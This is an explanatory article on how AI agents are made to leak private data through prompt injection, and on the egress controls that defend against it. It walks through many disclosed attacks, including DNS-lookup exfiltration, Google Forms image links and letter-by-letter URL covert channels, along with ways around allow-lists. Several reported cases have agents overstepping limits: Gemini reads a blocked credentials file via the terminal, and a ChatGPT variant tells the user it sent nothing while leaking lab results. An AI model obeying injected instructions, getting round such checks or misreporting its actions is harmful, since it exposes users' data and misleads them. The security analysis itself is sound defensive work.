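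A firewall around the agent's computer would help little here, because the computer's only outbound traffic is an ordinary message to Telegram, which the user wants the agent to send. PromptArmor would like messaging companies to let developers turn off link previews for particular chats or channels, so that people can keep previews in conversations without an agent.

### Tools that publish or send

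An attacker can collect data without running a server if the agent can post somewhere public. In May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving tools to language models. The user had a public code repository and some private ones, and asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in the public one. An attacker had written one of those issues. It led the agent to read the private repositories and include personal details from them in a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository that anyone could read.

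Every call in that attack went to GitHub, the service the user had asked the agent to use. Invariant Labs found no bug in the connector that GitHub could simply patch, and recommended restricting an agent to one repository per session. That would prevent the leak because it depended on the agent having access to private and public repositories at the same time. The restriction would also hinder developers whose work spans several repositories.

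McHugh mentions a similar case called IdentityMesh, in which an agent copied private email into a public comment on a GitHub issue. Email is a simpler route, since a hijacked agent with permission to send mail can email the data to the attacker.

Many agents ask the user before they take a risky step, and that approval works as an egress control if the user reads what is about to be sent. But the software can fail to ask. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used, unnamed coding agents. They intercepted the traffic between each agent and its model, and reverse-engineered the software where they could. All eight agents had at least one route for an outsider to inject instructions. In four, the researchers stole data from the user's machine without approval or any other action by the user, and in five they could run commands of their choice.

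If an attacker can get an agent to run code, that code can make its own network requests, so developers often run it in a sandbox with no network access. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three attacks, one of which got data out of a sandbox in Microsoft 365 Copilot that supposedly had no network access. Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the attack began with an email the victim never opened. When the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email, followed its instructions and ran code that sent confidential data to an outside server. Microsoft patched the flaw on 17 September 2026, between four and seven weeks after Simonovich's team, Cato AI Labs, reported it.

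### Messages and files that load something later

An agent can leak data by emailing its own user, even if nobody else can read the inbox. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could send such emails without approval. In May 2026, Willison described how an injection could use this to leak files. It had the agent write the user an email containing a remote image, with stolen data in the image's address. The data reached the attacker only when the user opened the email and the software displaying it requested the image.

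The data could include more than text from the agent's context. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, can create download links that work without a login. The agent leaked one of these links, which gave the attacker the whole file. Willison does not mention a fix.

Another of the ReLeak attacks used files instead of email. Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in it, and Microsoft's background software later followed the link without the user having to open the file. Microsoft patched this on 11 November, at least nearly three months after Cato's report.

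In both cases, a control that checks only whether the message or file is going to an outsider would let it through. Either the control must also check for remote addresses inside what the agent writes, or the program that opens the message or file must block them from loading. Many mail programs already let users block remote images, because marketers use these images to learn who has opened a message.

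### Typing without submitting

In February 2025, Rehberger tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that controlled a web browser with a virtual mouse and keyboard. Operator asked the user to confirm certain important steps. Submitting a form is an obvious step to confirm, so Rehberger built a page with a text box that sent each character to the server as soon as Operator typed it, without a form submission.

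Instructions in a GitHub issue led Operator to a website where the user was logged in. Operator copied private contact details from the user's account page and pasted them into a text box on Rehberger's page. The data left without Operator pressing a submit button, before any question about submitting could have come up.

Many legitimate websites also send text as people type it, for example to suggest search queries, so a control can't treat this behaviour as a sign of an attack. Because the text can leave before anyone presses a button, the control has to treat typing into a page as sending data to the page's owner, and decide whether to allow it before the first character is typed. The same applies to ChatGPT agent, which later replaced OpenAI's Operator and also uses a browser.

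### Domain-name lookups

Before a computer can connect to a website, it has to find the numerical address for the site's name. It sends a query to a name server, which forwards it until it reaches a server responsible for that domain. Anyone who owns a domain can run that server and record the queries it receives. An attacker can therefore have an agent look up a name in the attacker's domain whose first part is the stolen data.

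A domain name can hold at most 253 characters, with no more than 63 between dots. A long document would therefore take many DNS lookups to send, but a password or the size of a business deal fits in one. The lookup comes before the connection, so a firewall that blocks the connection does so after the data has left. McHugh notes that DNS lookups get through many controls that block web requests.

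SalesBleed, an attack that Zenity Labs disclosed in September 2026, targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Companies that use Salesforce often have a public form where potential customers leave their details, and Zenity's researchers put hidden instructions in one. When an agent later processed the entry, it retrieved company names and deal sizes from the customer database and leaked them through lookups (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). The attack didn't require anyone to click anything or the attacker to log in to Salesforce.

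After an image leak in 2025, Salesforce introduced Trusted URLs, a control designed to prevent this kind of theft by keeping agents from producing links to sites that a customer had not approved. The lookups bypassed it. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on 18 August. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reported that the same set of flaws also let an attacker post phishing messages to Slack through Agentforce.

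A company can block this channel by routing the agent's lookups through a name server that answers only for approved names. That works for software on the company's network. If the lookup comes from a user's browser at home, the company would need to control that device too, or keep the name out of the agent's output.

### Why checking the final answer is not enough

Some products use output filtering, which checks the model's answer before showing it to the user. A check limited to the final answer misses most of the channels above. People can mistake output filtering for egress control because both happen after the model has read the attacker's text.

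Links, images and the links that trigger previews appear in the answer. The other channels work through tool calls, which the agent usually makes before it writes its answer. The stolen data can be in a pull request, a typed line or an email while the agent tells the user only that the task is done. An attacker can arrange this. The poisoned ticket in the Cursor case contained instructions for the agent to report only a timeout that had since been fixed.

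Even for images, a filter has to recognise every form the markup can take. trackr.live describes a public detection rule that looks for suspicious image markup in tool output. The rule's documentation lists ways around it, including HTML image tags, ordinary links and style sheets that load a remote file. EchoLeak, an earlier attack on Copilot, used an unusual link format that Copilot's filter did not recognise.

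A check on the model's output can still be an egress control if it runs before anything acts on that output and can block it. GitLab's fix qualifies because Duo's software decides whether to display each image tag before the browser can request the image. Microsoft's text wrapper did not qualify, at least for images, because it ran after the browser had requested them.

If a chatbot has no tools and shows its answer as plain text only after a filter has checked it, that filter might cover every channel. But trackr.live warns developers to consider where the answer goes after it leaves the chat window. If someone pastes it into a ticketing system, or a code editor displays it, that program may automatically fetch a web address in the text.

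Monitoring has the same problem as blocking. In SearchLeak, the victim's browser sent the first request, so a company that logged only its servers' traffic would have missed it. Bing sent the request to the attacker, and only Microsoft could have seen it. Customers of a hosted assistant therefore depend on the vendor for part of their egress control. Microsoft made all three ReLeak fixes on its own servers, so its customers had nothing to install.

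### Demonstrations and attacks in the wild

Researchers produced all the leaks described above to show that they were possible. Their reports show that a route existed in a real product, which matters because the vendor had usually tried to close it. They provide little evidence of how often an attack would work, because most give no success rate and a demonstration needs only one successful run.

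There is much less evidence of criminal use. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public sign that SearchLeak was being actively exploited when Varonis disclosed it. Cato knows of no real attacks that used ReLeak, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents. Developing these tools does not mean that criminals have stolen data with them. McHugh discusses one malware sample, found in the wild by the security firm Check Point, that contained text intended to make AI systems that analyse suspicious files report the malware as harmless. This attempted injection had no return channel and wasn't meant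 to steal anything.

It is unclear how reassuring this is. Criminals may still find ordinary phishing cheaper, but these leaks would also be hard to notice. The user sees a normal answer, the outgoing request may go to a trusted service such as Bing, and many companies don't log full URLs. In several of the cases above, the request that reached the attacker came from a vendor's servers, where the victim had no logs.

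## Limiting where data may go

The simplest egress controls filter outgoing requests by destination. The operator writes an allow-list of permitted destinations, and software outside the model blocks requests to any others, without needing to identify which data is secret.

### From no network to fixed recipients

The strictest version permits no destinations. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works like this by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases for each task that Codex runs in the cloud. First, setup scripts download the software the project needs. These scripts have internet access and can use any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets and goes offline before the model starts work. On a user's own computer, the operating system blocks Codex's commands from accessing the network unless the user grants permission.

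An operator who wants the agent to reach only some sites can route its traffic through a firewall or a proxy, a program that receives each request and decides whether to pass it on. The firewall or proxy compares the host name, the part of a web address that identifies the server, with the allow-list. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes such a firewall, with a recommended allow-list. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its pull request.

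Products that run in a web browser can use a content security policy (CSP), a set of rules that a site sends with each page and the browser enforces. The rules list the hosts from which the page may load content. Salesforce uses CSP to help stop outsiders from running code in its pages, but the same mechanism can block data leaks through image requests. Each rule covers one type of content, so a developer can allow a host for fonts but not for images.

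Tools such as email don't take a host name, so the developer limits the recipient instead. The developer can set a fixed recipient by removing the "to" field from the parameters the model can fill in, or have the software reject any address that isn't on a list.

| Control | What enforces it | What it checks | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Operating system or virtual machine | Whether a program is trying to connect | Tools that run outside the sandbox |
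| Proxy or firewall | Software at the network boundary | Host name | Requests from the user's browser or another company's servers |
| Content security policy | User's browser | Host name and type of content | Requests from the agent's own tools |
| Fixed recipients | The tool's software | Recipient's address | Anything a message loads when someone opens it |

### Read-only requests still carry data

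Every web request has a method, such as GET, which retrieves a page, or POST, which submits data. Some controls restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant only for reading.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option to block POST requests from Codex in the cloud while allowing GET requests. It also gives an example of the kind of attack this would stop, in which a bug report asks Codex to run a script that uses POST to send the latest commit message to a stranger's server. But the attacker could rewrite the script to put the same text in the address of a GET request, so the restriction does not make an untrusted host safe to contact. It is still useful on permitted sites, where it prevents most uploads and public posts.

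To enforce the restriction, a proxy must detect which method a request uses, and encryption can hide the method. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, explains that the read-only mode on a user's own computer disables SOCKS5, a general-purpose way of relaying traffic, because the proxy can't inspect an encrypted SOCKS5 connection to check that it only reads.

### Why rewording doesn't help the attacker

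A control that inspects the data in a request can give different verdicts on different versions of the same secret, so an attacker can keep rewording or encoding the secret until a version gets through. A destination control allows or blocks a request based only on its destination, so translating or encrypting the secret does not change the result.

The attacker can still change *d*. Let *P* be the set of permitted destinations and *R* the set of destinations where the attacker can retrieve incoming data. Data can leak through the check only if *P* and *R* share a destination.

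Limits on where data may go also apply regardless of who gave the instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better models have reduced the likelihood, while wider access keeps increasing the possible damage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes one of the company's tests, in which a phishing message persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a plausible-looking instruction to collect cloud-service credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter on incoming pages would have had nothing to catch because the instruction came from the employee, but a block on unknown destinations would have stopped the transfer.

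The protection depends on three premises:

1. Every channel passes through the check.
2. No permitted host relays or stores data for outsiders.
3. The agent can do its task with a closed list.

If either of the first two is false, data can leak even when the control works as its developers intended. If the list is too short for the task, nothing leaks, but users will probably add hosts to it or turn the control off.

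### Channels that avoid the check

Administrators can turn off web search across an organisation for Rovo, Atlassian's agent for products such as Jira and the document system Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that with this setting, Rovo keeps the tool it uses to open search results. Hidden text in an uploaded file got Rovo to add data from tickets and documents to an attacker's web address and open that address without anyone's approval. Turning off web search did not cut off Rovo's network access, though an administrator could easily assume it did.

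PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the researchers. When PromptArmor published its findings more than two months later, Atlassian had sent nothing further and Rovo was still vulnerable.

The email application Superhuman used a content security policy (CSP) to stop its pages from loading images from unknown hosts. But its assistant could fetch web pages to answer questions, and the policy did not apply to those fetches. A prompt injection could make the assistant open any URL with text from the user's inbox attached.

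A sandbox with "no network" may still send out domain-name lookups. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes this gap in the container where ChatGPT runs code. Direct connections failed, as OpenAI intended, but lookups worked and could carry data out. The researchers built a custom "personal doctor" version of ChatGPT and gave it a patient's lab results. It told the user that it had not sent the file anywhere, while the researchers' server was receiving the patient's name and the medical assessment. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026.

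Amazon took longer to close the same gap. Its cloud division, AWS, runs code for agents in AgentCore Code Interpreter and advertised the service's "Sandbox" mode as completely isolated. In September 2025, the security company BeyondTrust reported to AWS that lookups still got out (BeyondTrust, 2026). AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. AWS said the sandbox needed lookups to reach Amazon's storage service. It closed the channel in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

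### Permitted hosts that serve outsiders

An allow-list can become unsafe without anyone editing it. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found that the Content Security Policy (CSP) for Salesforce's Agentforce still permitted images from my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it could be bought for as little as $5. Noma registered the domain and submitted hidden instructions through a public form for potential customers. When an employee asked Agentforce about the submission, the agent leaked customers' email addresses through an image request to that domain.

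This attack, ForcedLeak, succeeded because a permitted domain had come up for sale. According to Noma's statement in Salesforce Ben, Salesforce took back control of the domain. From 8 September 2025 it also enforced Trusted URLs, the control that SalesBleed bypassed a year later through domain-name lookups. Even a correct list is safe only while someone keeps checking who owns the hosts on it, so Salesforce had to fix both the domain and the software.

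The default allow-list for the browser built into Google's Antigravity included an unsafe host, webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a poisoned programming guide that led Gemini to collect a developer's credentials and open a webhook.site address. Gemini was not supposed to have access to the credentials file. When its file-reading tool blocked access, Gemini printed the file with a terminal command, so the restriction had the same weakness as Rovo's search setting.

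Google initially responded by warning new Antigravity users about the risk of data theft. Willison noted that Google's bug-reporting page listed such leaks as known issues that the company was working to fix. PromptArmor therefore published without first making a formal report.

Superhuman's CSP checked the traffic in this attack but let it through, because it permitted images from docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms as well as documents. Google Forms lets the owner of a form create a link with the answers already filled in, and opening the link submits them. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an email whose hidden text led the assistant to put private messages into such a link and present it as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, and the attacker read the emails in the form's responses. A single answer from the assistant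 leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The victim had only asked for a summary of recent mail and did not need to open the attacker's message.

The request that submitted the form was an ordinary GET, so restricting HTTP methods would not have helped. Superhuman received the report on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025, disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed its first patch on Tuesday. It continued to release patches until 11 January, some for further findings.

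PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes how the same trick worked a few months later on OpenAI's Codex app, which leaked emails to a Google Form through an image. PromptArmor reported the flaw in April 2026, and OpenAI fixed it. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses docs.google.com as its example of an address to trust. Whether trusting it recreates Superhuman's flaw depends largely on whether images may load from that host. PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* advises administrators to refuse images from the host unless they need them. It also warns against wildcard entries that cover sites where outsiders can publish.

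Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran code in a virtual machine that blocked nearly all outside domains but allowed api.anthropic.com, Anthropic's own address for programs that use Claude. This host was unsafe because it also stores files for anyone with an account. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the product's release in January 2026, describes an attack that used this storage. Hidden text in a Word document contained the attacker's API key, which identifies an account, and instructions to upload the user's largest file. Cowork sent the file, a loan estimate, to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval.

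PromptArmor demonstrated this on Claude Haiku, a small model, and showed in a separate test that Opus 4.5 would leak customer records the same way. Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. According to Forkast's later summary, Anthropic concluded that allowing api.anthropic.com had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic then put a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the session token issued to that machine, so a request with an attacker's key now fails.

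These cases make the second premise the hardest to verify. The operator has to know everything a host can do, including functions unrelated to why it is on the list. A host may also forward requests, as Bing did in SearchLeak and a Microsoft Teams address did in EchoLeak. Willison recommends restricting Claude's web fetch tool to domains that cannot leak data, but calls finding them "a tricky proposition".

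### Tasks that need an open list

A closed list suits an agent that fixes bugs in one project, since it needs only the project's files and a few sites that distribute software. No one can list in advance all the sites that an agent will need to research a subject on the open web. Allowing every site would let that agent work, but would not restrict where data goes.

OpenAI warns that choosing domains might take some trial and error, even for programming. It offers a preset list of about 70 domains that developers commonly use, including github.com, google.com and azure.com, but outsiders can have accounts on several of these services. Restricting Codex to read-only methods would prevent most uploads to them, but not a Google Forms submission if the entry for google.com also covers docs.google.com.

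Salesforce's customers faced a similar choice between convenience and safety when the company made Trusted URLs compulsory. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. A busy administrator may be tempted to approve domains just to stop complaints. GitHub lets customers switch off Copilot's firewall.

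A developer could instead have the agent ask the user about each new destination. Claude Code used to ask before every file write, shell command and network request, and users approved about 93% of the prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but people who nearly always say yes are unlikely to read each one carefully. Anthropic later added a sandbox that lets Claude Code write freely in the project folder and denies network access by default, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. A firm boundary can therefore make an agent easier to use, provided most of the work happens inside it.

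Codex has an option that sends requests for exceptions to a second AI agent instead of the user. This reviewer checks the requests for signs of data theft and can refuse them. It saves the user's time, but an attacker can try to deceive it, as with a judge model that filters input.

### Permitting an account and an operation

Cowork's fix suggests that operators should permit a specific combination of destination, account and operation, which is a better rule than a list of host names. For Cowork, that means allowing requests to api.anthropic.com only with the machine's own token and only for the functions the product needs. This rule would block the attacker's upload, which went to api.anthropic.com but used a different account.

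A rule has to define an operation by what the service will do, because the HTTP method doesn't always show this. A rule that permits loading pictures from a company's own Google documents would block submitting a stranger's form, even though both are GET requests. To enforce such a rule, software has to examine more of the address than the host name, and some controls check the exact address.

The narrower rule would not have helped in the other three cases. Preventing ForcedLeak would have required someone to renew a domain or remove it from the list. Antigravity's list should never have included webhook.site, because the service's main purpose is to record requests for whoever created the address. Rovo opened the attacker's address with a tool that the administrator's setting did not govern, so a better rule in that setting would not have helped.

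Data can leak through a legitimate operation on a legitimate account if outsiders can read the result, as with the pull request in Invariant Labs' GitHub attack. For services like GitHub, the rule has to specify a particular repository as the destination, and the operator has to know who can read it.

These rules are more work to write and maintain than a list of hosts. A proxy can often learn the host name without decrypting a request, but the account and the operation are inside the encrypted part. The operator must therefore either let the proxy decrypt the traffic or build the check into the tool. The work seems worthwhile for a handful of services that hold private data, but it would be impractical for every site on the web.

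### Codex and Lockdown Mode in 2026

In Codex, network access is off by default both in the cloud and on users' computers, so the agent can't install a missing package halfway through a task or test code against a live service. It can still search the web, because its search tool normally returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages.

The allow-list proxy is a separate setting from local network access and is off by default. If a user turns on the network without the proxy, commands can connect to any destination. The proxy blocks all outside destinations except those the user adds to the allow-list.

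Lockdown Mode applies a similar policy to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for business, education and healthcare plans, before its June release to personal accounts. The mode limits browsing to cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI already holds. If an injection tells ChatGPT to open an address containing a secret, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server receives nothing.

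The cost to users is considerable. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page that was current in December 2026, lists what the setting removes or restricts:

- Search results may be out of date or missing.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, though users can still upload and generate them.
- Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, and agent mode, which carries out tasks for the user, are off.
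- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, and code it writes in its Canvas editor cannot use the network.
- On personal accounts, connected apps lose live access and the ability to make changes where these conflict with the protections.

Company workspaces are more flexible, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off their apps. Administrators choose which apps and actions to permit, and OpenAI advises them to allow an app to write only when they are confident that no attacker could see the result. A company's protection therefore depends partly on its administrator's judgement.

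OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people whose position, work or data puts them at higher risk, and considers the added protection worth the lost features for them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the mode because its limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could fool. But he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

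The help page warns that data could still leak through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features and techniques not yet discovered. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex's network access, so someone who uses both ChatGPT and Codex has to configure each one. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, for example to run deep research. The mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory feature, so if memory is on, the model in that unprotected chat might have access to details from protected ones.

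## Limiting which exact addresses may be fetched

An agent doing research on the open web can't work from a short list of hosts, but it rarely needs to invent an address, because it mostly opens links that a search returned or its user supplied. A developer can therefore let it visit any site, as long as the addresses come from sources other than the model. Before each fetch, software checks for an exact match among the addresses those sources supplied. If the model has added a session token to the end of an address, there is no match and the software refuses to fetch it.

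Limiting fetches to a list of existing addresses would have stopped some of the leaks that got past lists of permitted hosts. Superhuman's assistant, for example, put private emails into a Google Forms address on a permitted host. That address could not have been on the list, because it did not exist until the assistant wrote it.

### Where the permitted addresses come from

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that runs before ChatGPT automatically opens a page or loads an image. Software checks whether OpenAI's web crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler discovers pages by following public links, as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the crawler has recorded the address, the fetch goes ahead. Otherwise the software either tells the agent to try a different site or warns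 the user and waits for a decision.

OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url and also applies it to its Atlas browser and Deep Research. An address the user types into a message seems to count as safe for the rest of that chat, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red.

OpenAI considered permitting only well-known sites, but decided against relying on this because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list would produce too many false alarms.

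Anthropic's web fetch tool, available to developers since September 2025, limits Claude to addresses from the conversation. Under the rule Willison (2025) quotes from Anthropic's documentation, Claude could fetch an address that had appeared in a user message, in the output of a tool run by the developer's own software, or in an earlier search or fetch result. It could not fetch an address it had generated itself or one that came from code it ran in Anthropic's container.

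Willison noticed a weakness in this. A "user message" is only a labelled part of the conversation, and many applications paste outside text into it. If a support program copies a customer's email into the user message, every link in that email becomes a permitted address.

An attacker can add addresses to a conversation by writing an email or a page that the agent will read. Getting an address into OpenAI's index takes more work, because the attacker has to publish a page and wait for the crawler to find it. However, the index leaves out many pages that users want, such as a document a colleague shared by private link.

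### Public addresses can contain secrets

OpenAI reasons that an address is much less likely to contain the user's private data if it was public independently of any conversation. OpenAI is right to say only "less likely", because public addresses can still contain private data. In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) collected 6.09 million addresses from public sources, mainly services that scan links for malware, plus web archives and sites where people paste text. Their software flagged 12,331 potential exposures, including 26 password-reset links, 83 API keys and 12 open sessions for signing contracts. People may not have published these links on purpose, since email providers and company security systems often forward suspicious links to scanners automatically.

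The flagged addresses make up 0.2% of the collection, but that isn't an estimate for the whole web. Ramadan and colleagues searched for sites and keywords associated with logins, payments and documents, which would raise the figure. Of the 232 flagged addresses they checked by hand, 28 were false positives. A crawler that follows links between ordinary pages might also find fewer private addresses than a malware scanner receives.

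These exposures do little to help someone steal data through an agent. A public reset link for a shop's website leads to the shop, so fetching it sends nothing to the attacker, who could have found the link without the agent. The greater danger is that an agent might open a page not meant for it, such as somebody else's contract.

A bigger gap in the reasoning is that the agent's decision to open an address can depend on private data, even if the address contains none. Suppose an attacker publishes 10,000 pages, one for each four-digit PIN, and waits for the crawler to record them. All 10,000 addresses are then public, and none was derived from a user's data. If an injection causes the agent to open the page that matches its user's PIN, the attacker learns the PIN from the server's log.

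### ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and a fake coffee shop

Attackers found this gap soon after OpenAI blocked the more direct method. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that the security company reported to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. The attack used the restructuring email that OpenAI later cited as its example of social engineering. Deep Research took an employee's name and home address from another message and sent them to Radware's server in a URL.

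OpenAI already checked the addresses of images, but Radware found no comparable limit on pages that the agent opened itself. The agent resisted sending readable personal details, but sent them after the email included an instruction to encode them, supposedly for security. Radware says the final version of the attack worked every time, whereas OpenAI later gave a success rate of 50%. They may have tested different versions, as Radware had several. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it did not pass through an employer's firewall.

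OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and barred ChatGPT from changing or adding to the addresses it was given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around this in September with an email that supplied a separate, ready-made address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening the matching addresses one at a time, which the new rule allowed because no address was changed.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reported that ChatGPT would now open links from emails only if the links were in a well-known public index. OpenAI published its account of the crawler's index the following month.

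The index makes ZombieAgent harder but does not rule it out. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the letter-by-letter method. Anyone with a fairly large blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, and an injection can tell the model which page stands for which character. Rehberger described this trick in 2023, but he considers the index a significant improvement.

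Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check or fail to use it. ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps once lacked the image check that the web version had. The Codex app's leak through Google Forms looks like a similar omission. No crawler could have recorded a form address containing a user's private emails, so Codex was evidently not checking its images against the index.

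Claude's rule failed because it let Claude follow links from pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited this in July 2026. Paul built a fake coffee-shop website that showed its hidden instructions only to visitors identifying themselves as Claude. The instructions claimed that AI assistants had to authenticate by finding their user's profile and could find it only by browsing letter by letter. Each page linked to longer addresses, one for each possible next letter. Claude followed the links and revealed the user's name, employer and home city.

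Claude had not been told the city. *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb's blog post about the attack, says Claude inferred it from the name of a high-school hackathon. A user who reads an assistant's stored memories may therefore underestimate what the assistant could leak.

Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. An attacker who wants Claude to choose among many addresses must now get them into Claude's search results, which is much like getting them into OpenAI's index. But Willison mentions no change for links in user messages or in the output of developers' own tools, so a developer whose mail-reading tool passes whole emails to Claude might still be exposed to an attack like ZombieAgent.

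How readily an agent follows these instructions depends on its training and prompt. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) reproduced the letter-by-letter method on a test agent whose developers had told it to follow any instructions it found on web pages. The test shows that the channel works, but it is weak evidence of how often a hardened model would use it.

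### How much a choice reveals

Suppose an attacker has *N* pages and can see which one the agent opens. If the agent is equally likely to open any of them, a fetch carries log₂ *N* bits of information. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. There are *N*^*k* possible series of *k* fetches, so a series carries *k* log₂ *N* bits.

With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, each fetch carries 5.17 bits, so ten fetches carry 51.7. That is enough for a random code of ten lowercase letters, which contains 10 × log₂ 26, or 47.0 bits. In Paul's attack, each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. dyb calculates that each fetch then carries 4.75 bits, and that about 30 fetches would carry 143 bits.

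These are tiny amounts compared with what an agent can send when it writes its own addresses. An address with 2,000 characters of encoded data, at six bits per character, carries 12,000 bits in one request. Sending the same data by choosing among 36 pages would take more than 2,300 fetches. The exact-address rule therefore makes it impractical to steal long documents, but not passwords, login codes or names.

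### What caching, fetch limits and delays achieve

Embrace The Red suggests two related improvements, which Rehberger had not tested. The software could cache each page for a few minutes, so that a second fetch would not reach the attacker's server, or forbid repeat visits within a session. Either would prevent the attacker from seeing the same letter twice.

The agent could still send a ten-letter code if it could fetch each page only once. Although 86% of random ten-letter codes repeat at least one letter, the agent could use the ten digit pages to mark the repeats. Ten fetches without repeat visits allow 36 × 35 × ... × 27 possible sequences, enough to carry 49.7 bits, which is more than the code needs.

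Hiding the order of the visits reduces the leak much more. Ten different pages can be opened in 10! orders, so an attacker who sees only which pages the agent opened loses log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits. The table compares the effects when the agent makes ten fetches from 36 pages.

| What the attacker can observe | Possible observations | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Every visit, in order | 36¹⁰ | 51.7 bits |
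| Every visit, but not the order | 3.2 billion | 31.6 bits |
| No page twice, in order | 36 × 35 × … × 27 | 49.7 bits |
| No page twice, and not the order | 254 million | 27.9 bits |

The capacity in the last row is too small for the ten-letter code, but it is enough for a six-digit login code, which needs only 19.9 bits. The attacker can also recover the lost capacity by publishing more pages. In ZombieAgent, Radware had a separate page for each character in each position, such as "a in first place" and "a in second place", which comes to 360 pages for ten positions. The agent never needs to open the same page twice, and the attacker can sort the visits afterwards, so the full 51.7 bits get through.

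Limiting the number of fetches proportionally reduces the information an attacker can extract. With 36 pages, five fetches carry 25.8 bits, while ten carry 51.7. To extract 51.7 bits in five fetches, the attacker needs 36², or 1,296, pages. Each time the defender halves the number of fetches, the attacker has to square the number of pages to extract the same amount, which soon becomes difficult, especially if a crawler must record every page and the model must use the right one. But an agent that researches a subject for half an hour needs many more than five fetches.

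The limit also has to hold across conversations. Radware stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data again in later chats. If a limit resets with each chat, an attacker can collect a few characters at a time.

A fixed delay slows a leak but doesn't reduce the amount of data leaked. If the software waits 30 seconds before each fetch, ten fetches take five minutes, and Deep Research often runs for longer than that. Random delays are more useful because they can change the order of requests that the agent has sent together, but not when the agent has to read one page before choosing the next, as in Paul's attack.

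Caching is much more effective if the software never makes a live request, as in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, because no information then leaves by this route.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied this kind of leak since 1973, when Butler Lampson published *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Lampson considered how to stop a program that uses private data from passing it to anyone but the program's caller. Blocking the program's normal outputs isn't enough, because it can also signal through covert channels, Lampson's term for channels not intended for communication. For instance, it might vary how heavily it uses a shared machine while another program monitors the load.

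dyb describes Paul's attack as a covert channel in this original sense. Reading memory, choosing a link and requesting a page are all normal things for an agent to do, and in combination they carry private data to a stranger. dyb also lists other things an outside observer might learn from, including the timing, order and number of an agent's requests.

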